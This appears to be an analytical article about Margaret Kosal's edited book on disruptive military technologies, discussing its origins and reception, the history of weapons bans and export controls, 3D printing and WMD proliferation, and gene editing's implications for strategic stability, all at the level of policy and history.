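# Margaret Kosal's Disruptive and Game Changing Technologies in Modern Warfare (2020)

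## The book, its key terms and its reception

*Disruptive and Game Changing Technologies in Modern Warfare: Development, Use, and Proliferation* is a collection of essays on new technologies that might change how states and armed groups fight. Margaret E. Kosal, a chemist and security scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, edited it. Springer published the 222-page book as an e-book on 27 September 2019 and in hardcover on 8 October 2019. Its copyright date is 2020, so citations give either year. For most chapters, Springer makes only the abstracts and reference lists free to read.

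According to her curriculum vitae (Kosal, 2024), Kosal earned a doctorate in chemistry at the University of Illinois in 2002 and co-founded a company that developed chemical sensors. She then moved into security policy, advising the Office of the Secretary of Defense on science and technology from 2005 to 2007 and the US Army's chief of staff in 2012 and 2013. She has taught at Georgia Tech since 2007 and, when the book appeared, was directing its Sam Nunn Security Program, a year-long fellowship that trains engineers and scientists in policy.

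The book grew out of that fellowship. In autumn 2016 eight doctoral researchers, from fields including aerospace engineering, chemistry and public policy, chose disruptive and game-changing technologies as their joint project for the year. Georgia Tech (2017) reported that they briefed the leaders of US Special Operations Command in Tampa in May 2017. They had also written two scenarios, "Feral City" and "WMD Trafficking in the Caribbean", to show how their separate topics fitted together. Two of those topics, human performance modification and the internet of things, have no chapter of their own. Kosal also brought in other authors, including Georgia Tech alumni and a former military fellow. By her count, students wrote or co-wrote eight of the chapters. These are better read as early explorations by people new to the subject than as the settled view of a field.

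Kosal's book brings together technical, military, historical and policy writers to connect three bodies of knowledge: scholarship on international security, the way armed forces innovate and buy equipment, and the science behind new technology. In a column about the book for The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, Kosal and Heather Regnault, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, complained that analyses of new technology seldom connect the three.

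### Where the terms came from

In 1995 Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen used the term "disruptive technologies" in the *Harvard Business Review* for a specific and rather odd pattern in business. A disruptive product starts out worse than the leading product by the measures that the leaders' best customers care about. It sells first at the edge of the market, to buyers who value it for something else, and improves there until it satisfies the main customers too. Their central case was the computer disk drive. Small drives held too little data for the makers of large computers, and established drive firms neglected small drives because they listened to those customers. Makers of smaller machines bought the new drives for their size. Within a few years the drives held enough data for the makers of large computers as well, and the established firms lost their lead because they had listened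 to their best customers.

Military writers were meanwhile arguing about a "revolution in military affairs". Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century in "Cavalry to Computer" (1994). He argued that new technology brings about a revolution only when armed forces build it into many of their systems, work out new ways of fighting with it and reorganise themselves around it. Regnault and Kosal apply the phrase to the American adoption of precision-guided weapons in the 1970s. By the Gulf War of 1991, the United States had combined these weapons with other technologies into a new way of fighting.

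By 2010 the business term had changed in meaning. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, a committee of the US National Research Council, with the Defense Intelligence Agency among its sponsors, defined a disruptive technology as one that triggers sudden and unexpected effects. This definition dropped Christensen's condition that the product begin as the inferior one.

Four years later, in November 2014, the Pentagon announced the "third offset", a strategy of seeking such technologies for itself (Marsili 2023, *Military Emerging Disruptive Technologies*). In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's other strengths, usually numbers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the two earlier offsets and what led to the third. In the 1950s the United States relied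 on nuclear weapons to balance larger Soviet armies. Once the growing Soviet arsenal made nuclear threats less believable, it turned in the 1970s and 1980s to precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and networks of sensors. China and others then studied the American victories in Iraq and modernised their forces. The United States responded with the third offset, which was vaguer than the first two and covered artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, closer teamwork between people and machines, directed energy, electromagnetic rail guns and hypersonic missiles.

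Directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser or microwaves, show how far the defence usage of "disruptive" has drifted from Christensen's. *Directed Energy Weapons Are Real . . . And Disruptive* (Obering, 2020) is by a former director of the US Missile Defense Agency who was then leading directed-energy work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Yet advocates promise that these weapons will beat existing ones on measures that armed forces already prize, such as speed, range and precision, and the world's leading military power pays for much of the development. In Christensen's scheme that is a sustaining innovation, the kind at which market leaders usually succeed. A hobbyist's drone with a grenade under it fits his pattern of disruption much better, because it carries little, does not fly far, and a rich air force has no obvious reason to want one.

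Later definitions cover both cases without distinguishing them. *Disruptive Technologies in Current and Future Warfare* (Giordano 2025), written by the head of a centre on the subject at the US National Defense University, counts as disruptive any innovation that "fundamentally alters the status quo" of capabilities and of economic, political and military power. *Disruptive Defence Technology* (Gopal 2021), a brief for India's Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, lists blockchain, 6G and extended reality alongside gene editing and drone swarms. A term this broad gives planners little help in deciding which technologies to buy or which to treat as threats.

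Kosal's book uses "disruptive" in the loose sense. In their column, Regnault and Kosal contrast technologies that improve existing capabilities step by step with those at the "bleeding edge" that make "disruptive, revolutionary" capabilities possible. They do not define "game changing" separately. Springer's description of the book applies it to technologies that may significantly alter military capabilities and create new threats to soldiers and civilians, which makes the two labels close to synonyms. Regnault and Kosal acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out a robust way to tell revolutionary technologies from merely better ones, and that the variables that might do it are poorly measured. They also suggest that the most significant operational threat may come from ordinary commercial goods used by adversaries, such as the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.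 This example is close to Christensen's idea of disruption.

The book examines particular technologies, whereas histories of military revolutions usually examine periods of great change. This approach suits its questions about who will acquire a given technology and whether anyone can stop them, because laws and export controls also apply to specific items. But a chapter on one technology can easily neglect the new doctrine and organisation around it, which Krepinevich thought mattered most. Kosal was aware of this risk. She and Regnault warn against technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides whether wars break out and who wins them, but they think it equally dangerous to dismiss technology's role.

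### The book's three themes

Regnault and Kosal group the book's concerns under three themes. The first is how new technologies are adopted, spread and regulated. They point out that most inventions never reach the market or never spread far beyond it. When one spreads widely, as the internet did, governments compete to shape the international rules in their own favour.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, distinguishes "proliferation" (spread from one or a few starting points, as with nuclear weapons) from "diffusion" (spread in every direction from many sources at once). He prefers "diffusion" for autonomous weapons because much of their hardware and software is sold commercially. Many of the technologies in Kosal's book are likewise dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so a government that wants to restrict their spread may find no single supplier to pressure.

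The second theme is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. The MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and sends each to a different target, shows how a technology can upset it. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, every warhead hits, and one hit destroys one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use all 100 of its missiles to destroy the other side's 100, and gains nothing. If each carries three, the attacker needs only 34 missiles and has 66 left, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first.

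The United States deployed MIRVs in the early 1970s, believing that its lead in making small warheads would last a generation. As *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts, the Soviet Union soon had its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads each. This is also a clear example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Regnault and Kosal expect competition over emerging technologies to sharpen that dilemma. They also ask whether dual-use technologies will make it easier for non-state groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

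Their remaining theme is more practical: what new technologies will do for military operations such as aviation, transport and supply.

### The chapters

Springer counts eleven chapters, including the introduction. The ten that follow it are:

- Rockie Rodriguez, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, asks whether treaties and bans limit the spread of new weapons.
- Kosal examines what new life sciences could do to strategic stability.
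- A. Conant considers whether additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, could help WMD proliferate.
- A chapter on machine learning and artificial intelligence looks at their use in countering WMD.
- Gordon covers directed-energy non-lethal weapons.
- A chapter on energy technologies, probably by Anmol Soni, asks what they could add to military capabilities.
- Kosal and Wes Stayton discuss metamaterials, engineered materials with possible uses in camouflage.
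- Sara Schmitt tries to predict the proliferation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.
- T. Chris Petty, a former Army War College fellow at Georgia Tech, writes on protecting aviation through disruptive innovation.
- Stanley-Lockman (2020), in *Revisiting the Revolution in Military Logistics*, returns after twenty years to the technologies that were meant to transform military supply.

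Some library catalogues add a twelfth item, "Conclusions and Recommendations". The introduction and the ten chapters above already make up the eleven items Springer lists, so Kosal probably planned a conclusion and dropped it before publication. If so, the book has no closing synthesis, and readers have to compare the chapters' uses of "disruptive" themselves.

Gordon's chapter is about non-lethal weapons. These include laser dazzlers and the Active Denial System, which causes a brief sensation of heat. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes their use in confrontations short of war, where a force wants to show resolve without escalating. Marsili cites Gordon's work as a rare case of attention to the ethics of new military technology. Adoption of non-lethal weapons has been slow. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to centralise their development, and LeVine (2024), in *When it Comes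 to Weaponry, Lethality Is Not Enough*, was still urging the defence establishment to take them seriously.

Soni's *Disruptive Technologies in Operational Energy usage* summarised the study she made as a fellow in 2016–17. She counted a technology as disruptive only if it could change operations as fundamentally as the shift from horses to tanks did, and she applied this test to power for individual soldiers, bases and ground vehicles. Better batteries and renewable sources would lighten soldiers' loads and reduce the need for fuel convoys, but she judged these changes incremental and doubted that they were disruptive.

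### Reception

Kosal's curriculum vitae lists one journal review of the book, four pages in *Defence Studies* in 2020. The book was the second most popular title in NATO's library in 2021, according to Georgia Tech's *Kosal's Book Named Second-most Popular of 2021 in NATO Library* (2022). The curriculum vitae describes this as recognition by NATO as one of its "Top Books of 2021". The ranking is good evidence that NATO staff wanted to read about the subject, but weaker evidence of what they thought of the book.

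At least one scholar who cited the book attributed to Kosal, as a research finding, a view she had only reported. Marsili opens his chapter's introduction by saying that Kosal "finds" that emerging technologies, once armed forces apply them, could upset the balance of power even more drastically than nuclear weapons could. The publisher's description of the book contains almost the same sentence, but it begins "Some have argued". Kosal's column with Regnault repeats the sentence with the same opening, and adds that the idea of a new class of weapons altering world politics "remains to be realized". The mistake is easy to make with a book that has "game changing" in its title and a publisher's description that leads with the boldest version of the claim.

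The record of such claims is mixed at best. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* collects American examples. Officials and contractors called the electromagnetic rail gun, which fires a projectile by magnetic force instead of an explosive charge, revolutionary and game changing. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021, after barrels wore out too fast and ships could not supply enough power. The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser in a converted Boeing 747, was meant to shoot down missiles just after launch, but the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, objected that the plan required a fleet of these aircraft to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Russia has used hypersonic missiles in its war on Ukraine, but Ukrainian defenders intercepted many of them, and the rest did not do significantly more damage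 than ordinary ballistic missiles.

The article attributes the pattern to the people and institutions behind the weapons. Developers plan around the best case and forget how similar projects overran. People need far less evidence for a claim they want to believe, because they ask only whether they can believe it, not whether they must. The armed services compete for money, which rewards managers who promise a lot. The American military also prizes a "can-do" spirit that makes caution look like defeatism. The Army's Future Combat System, a plan to link vehicles, drones and sensors into one network, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled. A RAND study found a belief among the program's managers that they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

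These cases are telling, but they cannot show what share of "game changing" technologies disappoint, because the article picked technologies for which somebody had already made an extravagant claim. *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, a 2020 essay in The Strategy Bridge, proposed the fairer test of examining whether lasting transformations or temporary disruptions have been more common since the First World War.

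Timing also complicates any verdict. The 2026 article accepts Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The article's best example is satellite navigation. In 1977 government auditors criticised the GPS programme because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. GPS is now part of nearly every mobile American weapon and vehicle, and the military worries that it depends on the system too much. Seven years after Kosal's book appeared, a technology in it that has so far had little effect may still be at as early a stage as GPS was in 1991.

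## Whether bans and export controls slow the spread of weapons

In this chapter, Rodriguez has to ask what leads states to adopt new weapons before judging whether treaties and bans limit their spread. In the abstract, Rodriguez proposes to look at what happened to weapons after governments tried to restrict them, in the hope of finding patterns and points of leverage, but states no conclusion. Rodriguez also gives "maintaining superiority" as a reason for getting such decisions right. That goal is in tension with arms control, since a ban that works usually also binds the state that proposed it.

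The chapter's sources range from the medieval church's ban on crossbows to the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers much of the same material in a long set of case studies, and is the source for most of the table below.

| Weapon and year of ban | What the ban covered | Whom it bound | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
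| Crossbow, 1139 | Use against Christians | Christians, on pain of excommunication | Widespread use by 1200 |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Use in war | States that joined the Hague declaration; the United States did not | Armies mostly avoid them; police forces and hunters use them |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Use, but not possession | States that joined the Geneva Protocol; many kept a right to retaliate | Little battlefield use in the Second World War; later use in Yemen and the Iran–Iraq war |
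| Biological weapons, 1972, and chemical weapons, 1993 | Development, production and stockpiling as well | Nearly all states | A secret Soviet biological programme; destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles by 2023; gas attacks in Syria |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Acquisition by any but five recognised powers | Nearly all states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Nine nuclear-armed states, where many had predicted 25 to 30 |
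| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | 162 states today, but never the United States, Russia or China | 94 countries destroyed more than 55 million mines; five states left in 2025 and 2026 |

### From crossbows to landmines

The crossbow is the stock example of a futile ban. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the church objected to it because it upset the social order by letting a commoner with a little training kill an armoured knight. They find this more plausible than some historians' view that the church objected to killing from a distance. Ordinary bows had a longer range, and nobody had minded them. Medieval rulers may also have disliked the threat to the social order, but they still hired crossbowmen.

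Expanding bullets have a soft or hollow point that spreads on impact and widens the wound. Armies have mostly given them up, although the 1899 declaration banning them provides for no inspections. No army expects to lose a war for lack of them, but they do have uses. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, and American forces have used them for hostage rescue and counterterrorism.

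The conference that banned expanding bullets also banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters they opened by hand, and Germany argued afterwards that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain retaliated with chlorine within months. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, yet gas caused about 90,000 deaths, less than one per cent of the war's total. In the Second World War the great powers again held large stocks, in several cases tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas each, and hardly used them in battle, although Japan used gas against China, which had none.

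The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further and required its members to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Chemical attacks have continued on a small scale. Syria's government used gas before and after it joined the convention in 2013, and Rodriguez cites a 2016 report of at least 53 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

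Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn.

Governments tried in 1980 to regulate mines, for example by requiring armies to mark minefields, but many armies ignored the rules. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban in Ottawa. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

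Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty bars a state at war from completing a withdrawal until the war ends. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign behind the ban, calls unlawful.

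Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar accounted for 1,891 of them. The article also reports new mine-laying by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine belongs to the treaty banning mines. Armed groups laid mines in a dozen other countries, and a treaty between states does little to restrain them.

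### Judging what a ban achieved

Scharre and Lamberth count a measure as successful whenever states show restraint, whatever the reason, so the last column of the table is not a reliable measure of how well regulation works. By their standard, one of the great successes is Japan, whose shoguns brought gun-making under state control from 1607 and let it dwindle. But Scharre and Lamberth themselves explain that for 250 years Japan had almost no battles in which guns would have been useful, which makes its restraint poor evidence for the power of regulation.

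Use of a weapon after a ban is equally poor evidence that the ban failed. That use would have to be compared with the use that would have occurred without the ban, which nobody can observe. Syria's gas attacks would count against the 1993 convention only if Syria and similar governments would have used no more gas without it. The nuclear treaty may look successful only because it is compared with a forecast of 25 to 30 nuclear powers that was too high.

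States most readily give up weapons they do not expect to need, which makes it harder to tell whether bans work. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans cover weapons of modest military value. They also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it holds, and that armies hold back in war because they fear retaliation in kind. If they are right, states would have shown the same restraint without many of the treaties.

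In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. The five states that left the mine treaty similarly dropped a ban once they feared Russia. These cases support the view that bans last only while the threat is low.

The mine treaty still constrained its members to some extent. Poland's withdrawal took effect almost exactly four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. According to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025), Lithuania's defence ministry had said it would begin formal talks on buying or making mines only after withdrawal. Both Lithuania and Finland were planning domestic production. A ban on making and storing a weapon therefore delays a state even after it has changed its mind. The 1925 gas protocol imposed no such delay,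 since its members could keep full arsenals and needed only an order to use them.

Richard Price, a political scientist whose 1995 article *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* is among Rodriguez's sources, disputes the idea that states ban only weapons they can do without. Crossbows, firearms and submarines all provoked moral protest when they were new but later became ordinary weapons, whereas gas did not. Price doubts that the difference is due to gas being cruel, since high explosives also maim horribly, or useless, since armies thought it worth stockpiling.

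His explanation is historical and relies partly on accident. The delegates of 1899 gave up little by banning gas shells, since no one yet had an effective one. The ban set gas apart as a category, and after the First World War diplomats could reaffirm the prohibition as already established. American chemical firms, lobbying for protection from foreign competitors, exaggerated what gas could do, which added to the public's dread of it. People came to believe that a civilised state did not use gas first, and each war without gas strengthened that belief. On this account, the first ban helped to change what states later wanted, so it hardly matters that they gave up little by agreeing to it.

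Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to deterrence. By 1939 both sides knew that gas would not decide a campaign and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. But the fear of reprisal that restrained the use of gas did not prevent the bombing of cities. Britain and Germany both feared such attacks and had promised President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians, yet they gradually came to do so after German bombers lost their way on 24 August 1940 and hit central London.

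Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling. "No gas" is a line that enemies can recognise without negotiating, whereas a rule allowing bombs on factories but not on the houses beside them is likely to lead to errors and suspicion. Price's history helps explain how the line on gas arose. His account is harder to tell apart from the deterrence account where the victim could not retaliate with gas, as with Italy's gas attacks on Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan's on China. Deterrence theory predicts those attacks, but they would also be expected if the taboo applied only among states that regarded one another as civilised.

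### Money and organisation as a rival explanation

Some weapons spread slowly for reasons unrelated to law or morals. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why. Lin-Greenberg sets out the theory's two variables in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a course at MIT. Financial intensity is what each unit of the technology costs, and it tends to be lower when civilian industry makes the same thing. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it works. Forces have more of it if they define their task broadly, experiment willingly and have not grown rigid with age. The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely any given state is to try it.

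Horowitz expects chemical warfare to spread fast because it requires little money and little reorganisation of the armed forces. He expects nuclear weapons, blitzkrieg and suicide bombing to spread at a moderate pace. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation, while blitzkrieg and suicide bombing are relatively cheap but require a force to work in a new way. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them.

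If the theory is right, the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves less credit than it usually gets, since the cost of a bomb would have kept many states from building one anyway. But the theory cannot explain why Germany and Japan, which could afford a bomb, have none. American security guarantees are part of the reason, and the treaty may be another part.

Gas and mines make a better test of bans, because both are cheap and easy to use and Horowitz's theory predicts that nearly everyone will have them. Gas did spread quickly between 1915 and 1939. But capacity cannot explain why armies then kept it in storage, or why almost every government later agreed to destroy it. It also cannot explain why countries that could easily have kept their mines destroyed 55 million of them. Lin-Greenberg notes that the theory deals with supply and leaves out why states want an innovation. Horowitz regards norms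 as compatible with his theory but incomplete as an explanation. His theory is arguably incomplete too, since it does not explain why a cheap weapon would become rare.

### 3D printing and the limits of export controls

Export controls are meant to reduce other states' capacity to acquire weapons, not their desire for them. Scharre and Lamberth think controls can at best slow a technology's spread, and that the length of the delay depends on how hard it is for outsiders to make the technology themselves. Nuclear controls have worked well because bombs are hard to build. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement to limit exports of missiles and uncrewed aircraft, has worked less well as drones have become easy to build. Controls can also backfire by driving a state that has lost its supplier to develop its own industry.

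*Additive manufacturing (AM) and WMD proliferation* (Conant, 2020) asks whether 3D printing could weaken the controls on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design, using plastic or fused metal powder. Control lists name parts, materials and machine tools, such as components for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and officials look out for suspicious orders. With a printer, buyers could receive the design as a file and make the part in their own country, on a machine sold for ordinary industrial work, so no listed part would cross a border.

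Export rules can cover designs as well as objects, but files are hard to withdraw once they are online. Conant's sources include the case of Cody Wilson, an American who posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol in 2013. By the time the State Department ordered him to take them down under arms-export rules, people had downloaded them about 100,000 times.

Conant nevertheless judged that 3D printing could not spread sensitive nuclear technology in the near future, because it cost more than traditional manufacturing and was more limited in the size and strength of what it could make. He worried more about delivery systems, but thought printing was unlikely to spread those either.

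Printing also does not remove most of the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. A printer cannot make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a state seeking a bomb would still need uranium, an enrichment plant or a reactor, and people able to design and test a weapon. Its centrifuge rotors would have to survive speeds that tear weak metal apart. A maker of nerve agents would still need the ingredients, which the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot write into a file. In Horowitz's terms, printing may lower the price of some components without providing the organisation needed to turn them into a weapon.

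Earlier writers were more worried. In 2015 Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe asked whether states might use 3D printing to build a nuclear bomb. Lindsey's *Printed Proliferation* (2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, found the concerns "worthy of serious consideration". In October 2018 Volpe co-chaired a workshop at the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation. According to the workshop report, the risks were "mostly theoretical" and export-control officials appeared to be ahead of the problem.

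Christopher Daase and colleagues (2019), writing in the month Kosal's book came out, were less confident in the officials. They warned that by the time governments respond to one printing risk, newer developments may have overtaken it. They also criticized earlier studies for dealing mainly with nuclear weapons. The same criticism applies to Conant's abstract, since its one firm technical judgment concerns nuclear technology, although his references also cover chemical and biological weapons.

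3D printing has affected small arms rather than larger weapons. Siluianov (2024), in *Printers of Mass Destruction*, describes a world "inundated with 3D-printed guns". A pistol needs no rare material and little skill, so a design file and a cheap printer remove most of the obstacles to making one. For larger weapons, Conant recommended that governments keep testing what printers can do, begin to update their control lists and work with the printing industry to get early warning. He also wanted intelligence agencies to reconsider how they detect weapons programmes, since a programme that prints its own parts would place fewer foreign orders for them to trace.

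## Gene editing and invisibility materials: Kosal's own case studies

A 3D printer would not do most of the work of building a nuclear weapon. A similar doubt applies to the two technologies Kosal examines in chapters she wrote or co-wrote. In one, she asks whether weapons made possible by new biology could affect strategic stability as much as nuclear weapons do. In the other, she and Wes Stayton ask who would gain if armed forces could make soldiers and vehicles nearly invisible.

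### Biological weapons and nuclear deterrence

Kosal had worked on the biological question for several years. In *Emerging S&T*, a set of slides from about 2016, she asked which technologies could compete with nuclear weapons in this respect, and under what political, technical and organisational conditions. She gave part of an answer in a May 2017 talk at Arizona State University. According to Georgia Tech's *Kosal on Catastrophic Risks of Emerging Tech* (2017), she said that traditional biological weapons do not challenge stability based on nuclear weapons, and that only something different from the weapons of the twentieth-century programmes could.

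Part of the reason is that germs cannot destroy a missile silo and take days to make people ill, so the victim would keep its arsenal and have time to retaliate. The older weapons were also unreliable. Yelena Biberman writes in her essay *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* (c. 2025) that experts long thought they were more likely to harm their users than their targets. President Nixon doubted their value on the battlefield and as a deterrent when he gave them up in 1969.

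In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which Kosal cites, the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they attacked with biological weapons. But it reserved the right to revise that promise as biotechnology advanced.

In *Emerging Life Sciences*, Kosal (2020) identifies CRISPR, a gene-editing system that scientists adapted from bacteria, as the most important recent advance. Carnegie Endowment (2024) likens it to a word processor's find-and-replace function, while Kosal uses a military comparison, remote "command and control" of the genome. Earlier methods were slow and difficult, but CRISPR let laboratories standardise and automate much of the work, which made it cheaper, faster and more precise. Kosal adds that many of the new capabilities no longer belong to a single state.

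She has been more careful about how easy the weapons themselves would be to make. A *Japan Times* column that appears in Georgia Tech's *Biotech Future of Promise and Peril Looms Larger and Closer* (2020) quotes her as saying that biological weapons "are perceived as (and in some cases, arguably are)" cheap and easy to produce compared with nuclear ones. That perception alone can persuade a government or an armed group to try making them.

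In 2016, the US intelligence community named gene editing as a potential weapon of mass destruction, but some specialists doubted that it deserved special attention. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (2018) that he still did not fully understand why it had been singled out. He did think that a deadly, contagious and untreatable pathogen would be among the most dangerous things on the planet, whatever technique produced it.

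### What happens to the models of stability

In her abstract, Kosal asks whether the assumptions behind traditional models of strategic stability still hold, but she doesn't list them. Those models usually assume a few nuclear-armed states that know who their rivals are, can roughly count one another's missiles, and would know at once who had attacked.

Kosal's point about the growing range of actors bears on the first of these assumptions, and Biberman challenges the other two. She writes that nuclear weapons come in two main types, whereas genetically engineered weapons could take countless forms, so nobody would know what to look for. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a biological attack might go unnoticed for some time and never be traced to the attacker. Secret programmes are also hard to spot among legitimate laboratories. Biberman cites a count of at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories,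 built or planned, in 27 countries, only one of which had effective oversight of research that could be misused. She concludes that such weapons would be nearly impossible to deter.

Kosal largely left the problem of tracing an attack to others. In a note to *CRISPR and new genetic-engineering techniques*, her later article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, she calls it an area "more than deserving of attention". But in *Emerging Life Sciences and Possible Threats to International Security* (2020), published in *Orbis*, she cites the uncertain origin of the virus behind COVID-19 to illustrate what is at stake.

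Secrecy makes these weapons alarming, but it also limits what a state can do with them. A government cannot deter anyone with an arsenal that nobody knows about. To make a threat, it must reveal something about its arsenal, and its enemies will then suspect it first if an outbreak follows. A secret attack would also leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place. An engineered disease might therefore kill as many people as a nuclear weapon without giving either side the same reason to strike first.

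Nuclear war seems more likely to start by mistake. A natural outbreak during a crisis could look like an attack, and investigators might need months to show otherwise. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work Kosal cites, described a "commitment trap" in 2000, in which a government that has threatened nuclear retaliation for a biological attack may feel bound to carry it out to protect its credibility. If the culprit is uncertain, the government might retaliate against the wrong country.

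### Arms control without anything to count

In *Orbis* Kosal argued that biosecurity requires "new models, not simple extrapolations" of Cold War deterrence or of more recent approaches to non-proliferation. One practical reason is that inspectors can count missile silos, but almost all the equipment for making a dangerous biological agent also has legitimate uses. Kosal counts defensive military research as a legitimate use, so her "dual-use" problem is wider than the usual division between civilian and military. The same work may serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, depending on what its directors intend.

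Her slides describe several responses besides treaties, including rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a database of genes shared by companies, and an FBI workshop with amateur biologists. In October 2015, according to Georgia Tech's *Kosal Speaks on Dual Use Research* (2015), she had asked whether responsibility for preventing biological weapons was moving from states to individual researchers. The measures in her slides may catch a careless scientist or an amateur with bad intentions, but they would do much less against a government's secret programme, and governments matter most for strategic stability.

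*Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) therefore concentrates on what governments want. It argues that states must believe they have a considerable chance of being caught, which requires better ways to trace an outbreak's origin. The United Nations has a mechanism for investigating alleged biological and chemical attacks, but no standing team. The mechanism relies on a roster of experts and laboratories and on contributions from a group of willing states. Biberman wants to go further and add a formal verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention.

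*The geopolitical turn in biotechnology* (2025), however, describes how the United States and China have since come to treat the field as a source of military and economic advantage. In April 2025 the chair of a US congressional commission called biotechnology a national security imperative. Biberman objects that out-innovating rivals will not be enough, and warns against starting a genetic arms race. Her worry is an example of the security dilemma, because research into defences is hard to tell from research into weapons, and each side has reasons to keep its best work secret from inspectors.

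### Skill as a barrier

Kosal's chapter cites a 2018 article in which Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley question how much CRISPR has changed. They argue that predictions of easy genetic weapons treat the technique as if it existed apart from the people and organisations that use it. Similar predictions go back at least to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told Congress that biotechnology meant "new and better biological weapons" for any country willing to break the norm against them. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley found little evidence that any state or terrorist group had used the new techniques to build such a weapon. The Soviet Union had tried, with large resources, but technical and organisational problems kept it from producing viable weapons.

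Much of their case rests on tacit knowledge. They describe two cancer laboratories that standardised their methods and equipment and still got different results. The scientists had to work side by side to discover that one team stirred its cells gently and the other shook them hard. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley also cite a study that found many researchers ordered CRISPR materials but few obtained publishable results. Researchers near the leading centres, in Berkeley and around Boston, did better. Even after a successful edit, a weapon's makers must still produce the agent in quantity, keep it stable and deliver it.

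Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They emphasize NgAgo, a rival gene-editing tool that a Chinese laboratory announced in 2016. Only 9 of 105 researchers in an online survey could get it to work, and the laboratory withdrew its paper the following year. These failures may show how much skill the tool required, or only that it did not work. Publication is also an imperfect measure of success, because someone building a weapon would not publish. Their account of CRISPR's technical faults describes the tool when it was six years old, and neither they nor Kosal considered how far AI might supply missing expertise.

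Kosal does not dispute the main point. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020), when someone asked her whether people could pick up tacit knowledge from YouTube, she cited Vogel's finding that complex science remains difficult even with the videos. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) holds that rapid advances lower the barriers for malicious actors, but those barriers could still be high.

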